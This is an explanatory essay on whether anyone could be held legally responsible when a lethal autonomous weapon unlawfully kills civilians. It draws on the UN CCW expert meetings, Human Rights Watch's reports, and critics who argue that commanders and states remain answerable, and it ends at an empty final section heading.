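# The accountability gap argument at the UN meetings on lethal autonomous weapons

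## The meetings and the kinds of legal responsibility

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose an army launches one over the countryside to destroy military vehicles. A bus full of civilians comes down the road, the weapon's software classifies it as a troop carrier, and the weapon destroys it. Neither the commander who launched the weapon nor the engineers who wrote the software intended to kill civilians. Can a court punish anyone for the deaths, and can the families sue anyone?

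Critics of autonomous weapons answer that in most such cases neither would be possible. They call the result an accountability gap, meaning unlawful harm for which no person bears legal responsibility. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out this view at length and concludes that states should ban the weapons. Human Rights Watch published it four days before a United Nations meeting on the weapons opened in Geneva. Others reply that commanders and states remain answerable whatever the weapon does. The two sides often have different kinds of legal responsibility in mind.

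Weapons close to the one in the example already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2014), reported on homing munitions that fly to an area and then search it for a pre-programmed category of target, such as tanks, and on loitering munitions that search for radar installations in the same way. The example assumes that the attack on the bus broke international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. But a proportionate attack on a military target can be lawful under IHL even if it kills some civilians, and an honest mistake is not always a violation. The example also leaves open how much the commander knew about the weapon's earlier errors, which can change the legal answer.

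### The informal meetings in Geneva

States discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty, in which the main text sets out how states join and five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The parties, which numbered 120 in April 2015, can negotiate more protocols. One of the five pre-emptively banned blinding lasers in 1995, and speakers in Geneva often cited it as a precedent. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

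In November 2013 they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the CCW's term for these weapons. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014. The UN counted 87 participating states, according to *Report on Activities* by Wareham (2014), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Outside experts opened the sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions, and government delegations then responded. Non-governmental organisations could also speak. *Humanitarian arms control*, a survey by Boulanin and Grip for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists responsibility and accountability among the legal topics. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two meetings, on 13–17 April 2015 and 11–15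 April 2016, which drew 90 and 94 states.

None of these meetings could make law. The mandate for 2014 was to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised, after which the chair would write a report on his own responsibility. The report was not binding, and, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* noted, the meeting issued no formal outcome. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records nearly the same terms for 2015. The 2016 mandate also allowed participants to agree by consensus on recommendations for further work, and UNODA confirms that they did. The CCW's review conference still had to decide on those recommendations later that year.

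### Four routes to responsibility

After an attack like the one on the bus, there are four legal routes by which someone might have to answer for it.

| Route | Who answers | To whom | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal responsibility | The person who committed, ordered or planned the crime | A criminal court, national or international | An unlawful act, together with intent or knowledge |
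| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | A criminal court, national or international | A subordinate's crime; effective control over that subordinate; that the superior knew or had reason to know; a failure to prevent or punish |
| Civil liability | The armed force or the manufacturer | The victims or their families, who bring the suit | Harm that resulted from negligence, recklessness or a defective product |
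| State responsibility | The state whose forces used the weapon | Usually the state whose people suffered the harm | Conduct attributable to the state that breached its international obligations |

Both criminal routes depend on a distinction that lawyers draw within every crime, between the act (*actus reus*) and the mental state that must accompany it (*mens rea*). A gunner who shells a bus because he hates the people on it commits the war crime of attacking civilians, but a gunner who honestly believes the bus is a troop carrier does not, even though he kills the same people. The mental state matters because of the purposes of punishment, which Human Rights Watch gives as deterring future crimes and giving victims retribution. The threat of prison can deter people only from something they are choosing to do, and retribution condemns a wrong that somebody chose. In the bus case, the autonomous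 weapon carried out the act but has no mind, and neither the commander nor the engineers meant to attack a bus.

Command responsibility exists because superiors can let crimes happen without ordering them. It is a crime of omission and does not make an officer responsible for everything the troops do. The superior must have known of the crime or had information alarming enough to call for further inquiry, and must have been able in practice to prevent or punish it. The doctrine developed around human subordinates, who can commit crimes of their own, and one of the main disputes is whether it can apply at all when the "subordinate" is a machine.

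In the case of the bus, civil liability would cover carelessness as well as intent and could bring the families money, though it cannot send anyone to prison and carries less condemnation than a conviction. However, immunity can block such claims. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, the passengers' heirs could not sue the United States, because its government keeps its immunity for combat activities in wartime. The manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was immune for the same reason. That weapon was not autonomous in the sense used here, so the obstacle is not new, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove it.

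A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. If the army that launched the weapon is an organ of the state, its conduct counts as the state's, and the dispute over the bus would be about whether the attack breached an obligation, such as the duty to take precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch accepts that one could assign this kind of responsibility to the user state "relatively easily", but doesn't pursue it because it is concerned with punishing particular offenders, which state responsibility does not do. States also usually bring these claims against other states, so a bereaved family may depend on whether its government is willing to bring one.

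In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the law professor Robin Geiss (2016) told the third meeting that traditional models of accountability typically rest on control, foreseeability, or both. Greater autonomy in a weapon reduces both control and foreseeability.

### The argument before 2015

That idea had reached the diplomats from philosophy. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Unlike the bus case, this involves no targeting error. The machine has reasons for the killing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify it.

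Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin and would make war crimes impossible to prosecute. He also claims that an autonomous agent's acts belong to it, and that other people are not responsible for them, to the extent that the acts come from its own ends and it formed those ends by reasoning from its own experience.

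Given those two premises, he considers who might be held responsible. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. And a system that learns will in time make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

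Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and answers for it if one does. Sparrow allows that the same approach may be good enough for a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense of being somewhat unpredictable. He denies that it is good enough for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what the machine does without determining it, and the officer would be blamed for a decision the officer did not make.

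The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, restraining it, destroying it or docking any wages it earned would be punishment only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers. He compares the machines we are likely to get with child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to fully control but not capable of full responsibility for what they do. An army can still decide that the officer will answer for everything. Sparrow objects that this is unjust to the officer, but he also thinks that holding no one responsible would be unjust to the people killed.

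Sparrow's conclusion is narrower than the phrase "nobody is responsible" suggests. He says that someone could be held to account, but not fairly, and that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery. If the weapon that hit the bus was a munition that matched shapes against a list of vehicles, then by his reasoning it is closer to the stray shell than to the machine that bombs prisoners. His argument is stronger for more elaborate machines, but those are also further from anything armies had in 2007.

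Philosophers also questioned Sparrow's claim that it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Such consent might well remove the unfairness. It would not by itself secure a criminal conviction, since agreeing to take the blame for an attack is not the same as intending it.

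Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), also written with the Harvard clinic, made the argument in legal terms. Its chapter on accountability quotes Sparrow and considers the same candidates for responsibility, plus the manufacturer, but it assesses each under legal doctrine and asks whether holding them liable would deter violations and give victims retribution. A programmer would be guilty of a crime only if they had caused the unlawful act intentionally. A manufacturer might face a product liability suit, but victims of war are often poor and displaced, and cannot realistically sue in a foreign court. The chapter concedes that command responsibility would probably apply to a commander who knew that the weapon might act unlawfully against civilians and recklessly deployed it anyway, which is relevant to the case of the bus. Its objection that punishing humans would not deter the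 robots is weak, because humans decide whether to deploy them and can be deterred.

Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised the problem with governments in an April 2013 report. He added the subordinates who deploy the weapons and political leaders to the list of candidates for responsibility, and he doubted whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to warrant criminal liability. Citing Sparrow, he concluded that if every candidate proved inappropriate or impractical, there would be a "responsibility vacuum", and using such a weapon should be considered unethical and unlawful. He also listed ways to avoid that result, including assigning responsibility before deployment, recording every lethal operation and reviewing the footage, amending the rules on command responsibility,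 and relying more on the responsibility of states. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that he asked for a moratorium on development, short of the permanent ban that Human Rights Watch wanted. When he presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, several governments proposed moving the subject to the CCW, as Wareham recounts.

At a meeting of 21 states and 13 independent experts that the ICRC held in March 2014, some participants gave the main reply to the accountability gap argument, which is that a gap can never arise because a human always decides to deploy the weapon. Many favoured state responsibility as the proper framework. Others asked how anyone could answer for a machine they had no control over.

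Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also taught at the Harvard clinic, put the critics' case to the first CCW meeting on 15 May 2014. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, she granted that a person who used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime could presumably be convicted. She was troubled by the case in which the robot "unexpectedly committed an unlawful act". The bus example is a case of this kind. She argued that nobody would be directly responsible for the decision to attack, and that a commander who could not foresee the act could not prevent it or punish the robot afterwards. US law generally gives defence contractors immunity from civil suits, and many victims would lack the means to sue. She called the result a "potentially insurmountable accountability gap" and asked for a pre-emptive ban. She did not discuss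 state responsibility.

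## The case that no one could be held responsible

Docherty made the argument in a short speech in 2014. *Mind the Gap*, published on 9 April 2015 with Docherty as lead author, sets it out over 38 pages and draws on the judgments of war crimes tribunals and American courts. Docherty said in the press release that words like "accident" and "glitch" would trivialise the harm these weapons could do (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

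Docherty took the argument to Geneva the following week, speaking at a lunchtime briefing for delegates on Monday 13 April alongside the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' invitation, *Time for Swift Action* (2015), billed the briefing as an explanation of why international law needed a pre-emptive ban. On Thursday 16 April, Harvard Law School reports, she addressed the experts' meeting. Wareham records that her session dealt with human rights and ethics, while a separate one covered international law. Her slides, *Human Rights Implications of Fully Autonomous Weapons*, therefore presented the gap as a threat to the right to a remedy, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees to anyone whose rights have been violated. She also argued in one slide that holding people liable for acts they neither knew about nor could prevent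 would be unfair, as well as impossible under existing law.

The argument concerns "fully autonomous weapons", which select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A weapon with a human supervisor still counts if the supervision is too limited to matter. The weapon that hit the bus qualifies if nobody reviewed its choice of target before it struck. Human Rights Watch considers only personal accountability, including that of companies, and judges each legal route by whether it would deter future violations and give victims retribution. Under this demanding test, compensation is welcome but not sufficient, so a remedy that pays the families in full and blames nobody fails.

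International law gives the test some support. The Fourth Geneva Convention and its first Additional Protocol oblige states to prosecute "grave breaches", such as wilfully targeting civilians or launching an attack in the knowledge that it will be disproportionate. Both examples involve someone who means to do wrong or knows they are doing it, so it isn't obvious that the duty to prosecute covers the bus case, where nobody did either. The right to a remedy is broader and can include civil suits as well as prosecutions.

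### Direct responsibility

Until now, whoever chose the target has always been a person whom a court could try. Here, the weapon itself carried out the attack. A soldier who did the same thing on purpose could go to prison, but Human Rights Watch gives three reasons why a court could not convict the machine. It has no intentions, so it cannot have the mens rea that a crime requires. International tribunals generally have jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings. And Human Rights Watch agrees with Sparrow that, even if states changed that rule, nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer.

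A court could convict a commander who launched the weapon intending to kill civilians, even though the machine picked the particular victims. The commander in the bus case, however, launched it to attack military vehicles. On this account it makes no difference whether one treats the weapon as a soldier, which the commander never ordered to attack the bus, or as a tool, whose attack on the bus the commander probably did not foresee. The only human decision left to judge is the launch, so a court would have to decide whether launching the weapon in those circumstances amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately.

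*Mind the Gap* is not quite consistent about what a commander must have intended or known to be held responsible. The section on direct responsibility requires an intention to commit a crime, but the introduction to the same chapter accepts "at least knowledge" of the robot's criminal act. The difference matters for a commander who knows that the weapon sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers and launches it over a busy road anyway. In 2012 Human Rights Watch thought that command responsibility would probably cover such a commander.

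The same analysis applies to programmers and manufacturers, according to a footnote. The engineers in the bus case did not intend to kill civilians either, and they may have known less than the commander about the conditions the weapon would operate in, which would make intention even harder to prove. Even if someone did intend to kill civilians, prosecutors might struggle to show who, because the operator and the programmers each give the machine something like orders and could blame each other.

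### Command responsibility

When a human gunner deliberately shells a bus, his commander may also be guilty for letting it happen. Human Rights Watch compares a fully autonomous weapon to the gunner, because the weapon makes its own targeting decisions, and asks whether the weapon's commander could be liable in the same way. It finds four obstacles, relying mainly on judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

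The first obstacle is that no crime has taken place. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a complete offence, with both the act and the mental state, and a weapon cannot have the mental state. Human Rights Watch cites Guénaël Mettraux's textbook *The Law of Command Responsibility* for this rule, but no court judgment. If the point is correct, command responsibility cannot apply to the bus case or any other, and the summary of *Mind the Gap* accepts that it "would never be available". The remaining obstacles matter only if a court is willing to treat the weapon's act as though it were a crime.

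Such a court would have to ask what the commander knew. The commander could have actual knowledge of a coming attack only if the weapon reported its target beforehand. But if someone could review that report and veto the strike, the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous, so the difficulty of proving knowledge follows partly from the definition of full autonomy.

More often the issue would be whether the commander had reason to know. In the 2008 appeal of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general tried over the shelling of Dubrovnik, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether he had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. In its 2004 appeal judgment on Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the tribunal ruled out convicting a commander who had no such information and was merely negligent in failing to find out.

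The *Strugar* judgment also allows past offences by a group of subordinates to serve as a warning of future ones, but it is unclear how this would apply to machines. If one weapon has already destroyed a bus, commanders might be on notice about that weapon alone, every weapon of the same model, or everything that runs the same software. It is also unclear whether a record of mistaking civilians for soldiers would warn them that the weapon might misjudge whether an attack was proportionate. Human Rights Watch leaves these questions open and concludes that the uncertainty would make the doctrine hard to apply. In one respect, the doctrine may be easier to apply to machines than to soldiers, because all copies of a program have the same faults, which is not necessarily true of the members of a platoon. If so, the bus commander's liability could depend on whether headquarters had learned of an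 earlier mistake by any copy of the weapon.

The next obstacle to holding commanders responsible is the requirement that they could have prevented or punished the crime. Punishing a machine makes no sense, which leaves prevention. On this point the argument relies on the text of the tribunal's statute and the Additional Protocol, which require commanders to take the necessary measures. A weapon may attack faster than anyone can intervene. Communications may also fail, and proponents of autonomy often cite the ability to operate without them as an advantage. Judges who know little about robotics might also hesitate to reject a commander's claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch admits that a commander can always prevent an attack by not deploying the weapon, but replies that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of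 having it. That reply explains why commanders would deploy the weapon, but doesn't show that they were unable to prevent the attack.

Lastly, a superior must have effective control over the subordinate. The UN tribunal for Rwanda, in its *Kayishema* judgment (1999), treated the material ability to control subordinates as the main test of the doctrine. The Yugoslav tribunal, in its 2001 appeal judgment in the *Čelebići* case about a prison camp in Bosnia, referred to the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct" and held that formal authority may not be enough. An officer formally in charge of the weapon could therefore have no liability for what it did during a communications failure or a malfunction. But if control means the ability to prevent or punish, this obstacle largely repeats the previous one.

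The knowledge requirement also creates what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability-free period". Suppose the army has a hundred of these weapons in the field, and all of them mistake buses for troop carriers. Nobody is criminally liable for the buses they attack before a report of the first strike reaches the commander, because until then the commander has no notice of the problem. If human gunners were killing the passengers on purpose, their commander might not know either, but each gunner would be guilty of his own crime.

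The contrast between human soldiers and autonomous weapons holds for deliberate killing. It is weaker for honest mistakes, because a human gunner who made one would not be guilty of attacking civilians either. In human armies, too, errors sometimes accumulate before anyone notices a pattern. Autonomous weapons could kill more people in that time by repeating one error across a whole fleet.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

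Civil liability does not require intent, so the families might claim that the army was negligent in using the weapon above a road with civilian traffic. Human Rights Watch tests such claims mainly against US law. It chose US law partly because US companies are among the leaders in the technology, and partly because American courts have a reputation for favouring plaintiffs, so victims who fail there are unlikely to do better elsewhere. The families would have to pay to sue from abroad and would need technical experts, and the government might withhold the software as a state secret.

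The US armed forces would then probably be immune. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the US government for many wrongs, but it has three exceptions that matter here:

- The discretionary function exception protects choices of policy, which could include choosing to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment.
- The combatant activities exception protects what the forces do in wartime, and courts have applied it to conflicts without a declaration of war.
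- The foreign country exception bars claims that arise abroad, even if officials planned the conduct at home. It defeated a claim over an engineer who died in a take-off crash at a US airbase in Canada.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) is the nearest real case to the bus, because the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board, after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. The victims' heirs accused the government of operating the ship negligently and the companies behind its Aegis air-defence system of design defects, but their suit failed. Other countries protect their forces too. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the families of soldiers who died in Iraq sue the Ministry of Defence, but it preserved immunity for high-level policy and for decisions "made in the heat of battle".

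Manufacturers have a separate defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a manufacturer is not liable for the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer did not conceal dangers it knew of. Human Rights Watch expects armed forces to be closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, so it thinks this defence would usually succeed. It grants that the defence would not cover an off-the-shelf product or a design that officials had rubber-stamped.

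It also argued that manufacturers share the military's immunity for claims arising from combat, citing *Koohi* and a failed suit over a missile that struck friendly forces on the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. That argument is much weaker since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A former soldier sued a military contractor after one of its Afghan workers, a Taliban operative, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combatant activities. The justices disagreed by six votes to three. They held that the combatant activities exception does not itself apply to contractors, and that working in a war zone does not protect a company from being sued over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. The *Boyle* defence survives, and weapons manufacturers may still try to rely on *Koohi*,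 because the contract in *Hencely* was for services and the majority did not discuss the earlier case.

The bus families' chances against the company would now depend heavily on its contract. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner, specifies only its cooling capacity, and leaves the construction to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can still be sued over how it built the air conditioner. An army arguably does something similar when it orders a weapon that can tell troop carriers from civilian vehicles and leaves the company to work out how.

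The families would still have to prove a defect. In American law a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Human Rights Watch doubts that this kind of claim extends to software, because courts have generally applied it to tangible flaws. The wreckage alone would not prove a defect either. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. But a weapon that works as designed may lawfully kill some civilians. Lawful incidental harm is a less plausible explanation for the bus, which was itself the target. The families would still have to show that the software had malfunctioned, though, and its designers may instead never have planned for a bus like that one.

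A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, and US courts have two tests for it. The first is whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Courts have declined to use this test even for airbags and cruise control, reasoning that consumers have no settled expectations of such complicated technology. Under the second, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits. A manufacturer could count the protection of friendly soldiers as a benefit, and Human Rights Watch thinks that plaintiffs would find few similar weapons to offer as safer alternatives. This claim about alternatives seems the least convincing step in its account of civil law, because the same weapon with a person confirming each target is an obvious alternative. Human Rights Watch is more persuasive when it predicts that courts would see the army that commissioned the weapon as responsible, rather than the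 company, since they have rejected claims against manufacturers of custom-made trains and factory equipment. The army, however, is immune from suit.

A no-fault scheme would avoid these difficulties by paying victims on proof of harm alone. The United States compensates people for vaccine injuries this way, and legal scholars have proposed the same for self-driving cars. The families in the bus case would file a claim with the government that used the weapon and would not have to show that anyone had been careless. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this, or that autonomous weapons have the social value that justifies special treatment for vaccines. Its main objection is that compensating people for a harm is different from condemning it, and would do little for deterrence or retribution. It raises the same objection to the voluntary payments that some armed forces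 offer civilian victims without accepting fault. The objection is stronger on retribution than on deterrence, because a government that had to pay the victims every time would have at least a financial reason to keep the weapons away from roads.

### From a gap to a ban

Even if all of this is right, only the responsibility of persons is missing, since Human Rights Watch concedes that the state using the weapon would still be answerable. Readers who think the law of war works mainly by holding states to their obligations will therefore find the gap much smaller than readers who want somebody punished.

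Governments could also try to close an accountability gap by changing the law, so a gap does not lead directly to a ban. *Mind the Gap* rejects two possible changes, giving courts jurisdiction over machines and paying victims without proof of fault. It does not consider creating a new offence, such as recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon. This offence would be compatible with the claim in Docherty's slides that it is unfair to punish people for what they could neither know nor prevent, because a reckless commander has been warned of the danger and could have chosen not to deploy the weapon.

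Governments could also restrict where and when armed forces use the weapons. The law professor Michael Schmitt had pointed out that some battlefields contain no civilians. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had suggested using the weapons against mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles, where millions of lives might be at stake. Human Rights Watch replies that such limits would not hold once the weapons were in national arsenals. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. It adds that repressive governments and armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons and override any restrictions in the software. Monitors would also have to judge each use separately and would argue over what counts as a populated area, whereas a ban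 would make every use a violation.

The history of cluster munitions is evidence that armies stretch the limits on a weapon they already own. The point about repressive governments is weaker, because a government that ignores restrictions can ignore a ban too. Human Rights Watch answers that a ban would stigmatize the weapons enough to influence even states that never joined the treaty. The case for a ban depends on that prediction about how states would behave, and the tribunal judgments and immunity rules in the rest of *Mind the Gap* are not evidence for it.

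## The case that commanders and states remain responsible

Many military lawyers do not accept that there is an accountability gap, so they never reach the question of a ban. Human Rights Watch looked for a guilty mind when the weapon attacked the bus, but its critics look at the earlier moment when an officer decided to launch the weapon over that road on that day.

### The weapon as a tool

Schmitt (2013) made this argument in a reply to *Losing Humanity*, two years before *Mind the Gap* appeared. Even if no human controls a particular attack, he wrote, a human decided how to program the weapon. A programmer who set it up to commit war crimes would be responsible for them, and so would a superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use. Schmitt thought such a case improbable and much less likely than someone using an ordinary weapon in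 the wrong place. In his view, an operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who orders the attack, or who knows it is coming and fails to stop it, is also guilty.

On this view the weapon is a tool, and the human operator is the subordinate whose crimes the commander must prevent. It no longer matters that a machine cannot commit a crime, because the operator can. Marco Sassòli, a specialist in the law of war, moved further from comparing the weapon to a subordinate. According to *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), he argued in 2014 that a commander's liability for an autonomous weapon would be closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility.

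IHL also requires whoever launches an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Schmitt gives the example of sending a drone ahead to find the enemy's position before releasing the autonomous weapon. The law also forbids using an autonomous weapon where a human-controlled one would probably do the job as well, with less expected harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. If the commander in the bus case had a drone available and did not use it to check the road, the commander may have broken the law before the software made any mistake.

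However, breaking the law of war is not always a crime. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin point out that international law does not criminalise a failure to take precautions. They add that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, so the charge Schmitt relies on is less secure than he makes it sound.

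Charles Dunlap, a law professor and retired US Air Force general, replied directly to *Mind the Gap* in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (Dunlap, 2016). He concedes that nobody can "guarantee" accountability, but maintains that the law already has sufficient tools to impose it where appropriate. He would rather develop norms for the weapons than ban them. His test, summed up in *Autonomous weapons and the law* (Dunlap, 2018), is that the person who activates the weapon must understand it reasonably well and have good grounds for expecting it to comply with the law of war in the circumstances. He also denies that a weapon is lawful only if courts could convict someone for what it does. States that review a new weapon under the first Additional Protocol do not have to consider whether anyone could be convicted.

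Human Rights Watch had anticipated the comparison with a tool and answered that calling the weapon a tool does not establish the missing intent. If the commander in the bus case had studied the weapon and had good reason to expect that it would attack only military vehicles, the commander would not be at fault under Dunlap's rule, and nobody would be to blame for the passengers' deaths.

Both sides spoke at the third CCW meeting, on 13 April 2016. The lawyer Roberta Arnold told delegates that a programmer, deployer or operator could be held accountable for misusing the weapon, according to *Laws for LAWS* (Acheson 2016), a bulletin from a disarmament group that favours a ban. Docherty repeated that it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for what a robot did unforeseeably after deployment. These statements are compatible, since Arnold was talking about misuse and Docherty about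 a weapon that goes wrong in proper use. Nobody knows how many unlawful killings would result from each.

### Recklessness and negligence

If a commander knows that an autonomous weapon sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers and launches it over a busy road anyway, lawyers call this recklessness, which means knowingly running a risk. Negligence is failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

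Whether a reckless attack is a war crime depends on the court. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols counts recklessness as a form of acting "wilfully" but excludes ordinary negligence, and the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda also accepted recklessness. If that interpretation is right, the accountability gap is considerably smaller than it would be if prosecutors had to prove an intention to kill civilians.

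The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter. Unless a particular crime has its own rule, Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In its judgment on the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the court took that awareness to mean "virtual certainty". McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, concludes that recklessness is therefore not enough to convict the direct perpetrator of the relevant war crimes. If a weapon misidentifies one bus in fifty, its commander cannot be virtually certain that it will misidentify the next one. Across a thousand encounters, at least one such mistake is almost inevitable, but whether that would satisfy Article 30 is untested.

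Prosecutors could still use the Rome Statute if they chose the charge carefully. The crime of attacking civilians requires that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, which the bus commander did not. Murder, or "wilful killing" in a war between states, requires an intentional killing and awareness of the facts that gave the victims their protected status. McDougall sees "a good chance" of convicting someone of murder or wilful killing if they deployed a weapon in an area full of civilians, knowing that it could not reliably tell who was taking part in the fighting. She thinks both kinds of charge would probably succeed against a decision-maker who kept using a weapon after it became clear that a programming error made it attack indiscriminately. She is more doubtful about a commander with no such warning. Even in a court that accepts recklessness, the prosecution might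 fail to show that a reasonable person would not have used the weapon.

Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that many cases would depend on recklessness, and thought international criminal law was poorly equipped to prosecute it. Dunlap responds with the standard of the "reasonable military commander", which lawyers use to judge whether an attack was proportionate. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Dunlap suggests that a commander who falls short of this standard with an autonomous weapon may be criminally culpable. The standard shows that an attack was unlawful, but a conviction also requires a guilty mind. The standard also concerns civilians killed incidentally in an attack on something else, whereas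 the weapon aimed at the bus itself.

Command responsibility has a lower threshold, which varies between courts. The Yugoslav tribunal's "reason to know" standard required the superior to have alarming information already. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes they "should have known" about, given the circumstances at the time. When ICC judges sent the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial in 2009, they held that this newer standard gives commanders a more active duty to find out what their forces are doing. A commander who never asked for an autonomous weapon's test results might escape liability under the older standard but not under Article 28. The article is more lenient towards civilian superiors, because a prosecutor must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

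Article 28 helps less with autonomous weapons than this comparison suggests. It requires less knowledge on the commander's part, but it still requires a crime by forces under their command. Alessandra Spadaro called her 2023 article on the doctrine *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. If the operator acted lawfully and the machine cannot commit a crime, there was no crime for the commander to have known about. Article 28 is most useful against a superior who should have noticed that human subordinates were using the weapon criminally.

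Some lawyers would change the doctrine to cover machines. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, proposes "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who buy a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in reviewing it. Crootof argues that all such proposals would in effect make negligence a war crime. In her view, lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal, and the few prosecutions that went ahead would look political. It would also be hard to justify punishing carelessness with an autonomous weapon while ignoring equally deadly carelessness with artillery.

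There are precedents for punishing negligence. In 1921, a court in Leipzig convicted a German captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. Crootof thinks that tribunals tend to hold superiors to something like a gross negligence standard, and this has not turned every commander into a criminal. Her objection is convincing against punishing simple carelessness, but not against a new offence of reckless deployment, since she already accepts recklessness as a basis for guilt.

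Neha Jain, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told delegates at the April 2016 meeting that control in criminal law is the ability to carry out or obstruct an offence according to one's will, and that a person must have it at the time of the act. An officer who launched the weapon an hour before it found the bus may have had no such control when it struck. Jain's book chapter *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) describes the weapon's conduct as partly that of a weapon and partly that of a combatant. No single theory of liability covers everyone involved, from programmers to political leaders, but she thinks it may be possible to see their actions as creating overlapping criminal and civil responsibility.

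Marta Bo, one of the SIPRI researchers, predicts in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that as people move from firing weapons to supervising them, prosecutors will increasingly charge them with failing to supervise. Courts would ask less about what the accused wanted and more about whether the risk to civilians was foreseeable and understandable. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

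She also warns of the opposite danger, that courts will convict the wrong person. As automated systems took over more of the flying of aircraft, pilots were still held responsible for some accidents. An officer who had twenty seconds to supervise a machine could become a similar scapegoat. A broad offence of failing to supervise would formally close the gap, but it would revive Sparrow's complaint that the officer is taking the blame for somebody else's decision.

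### Making the state pay

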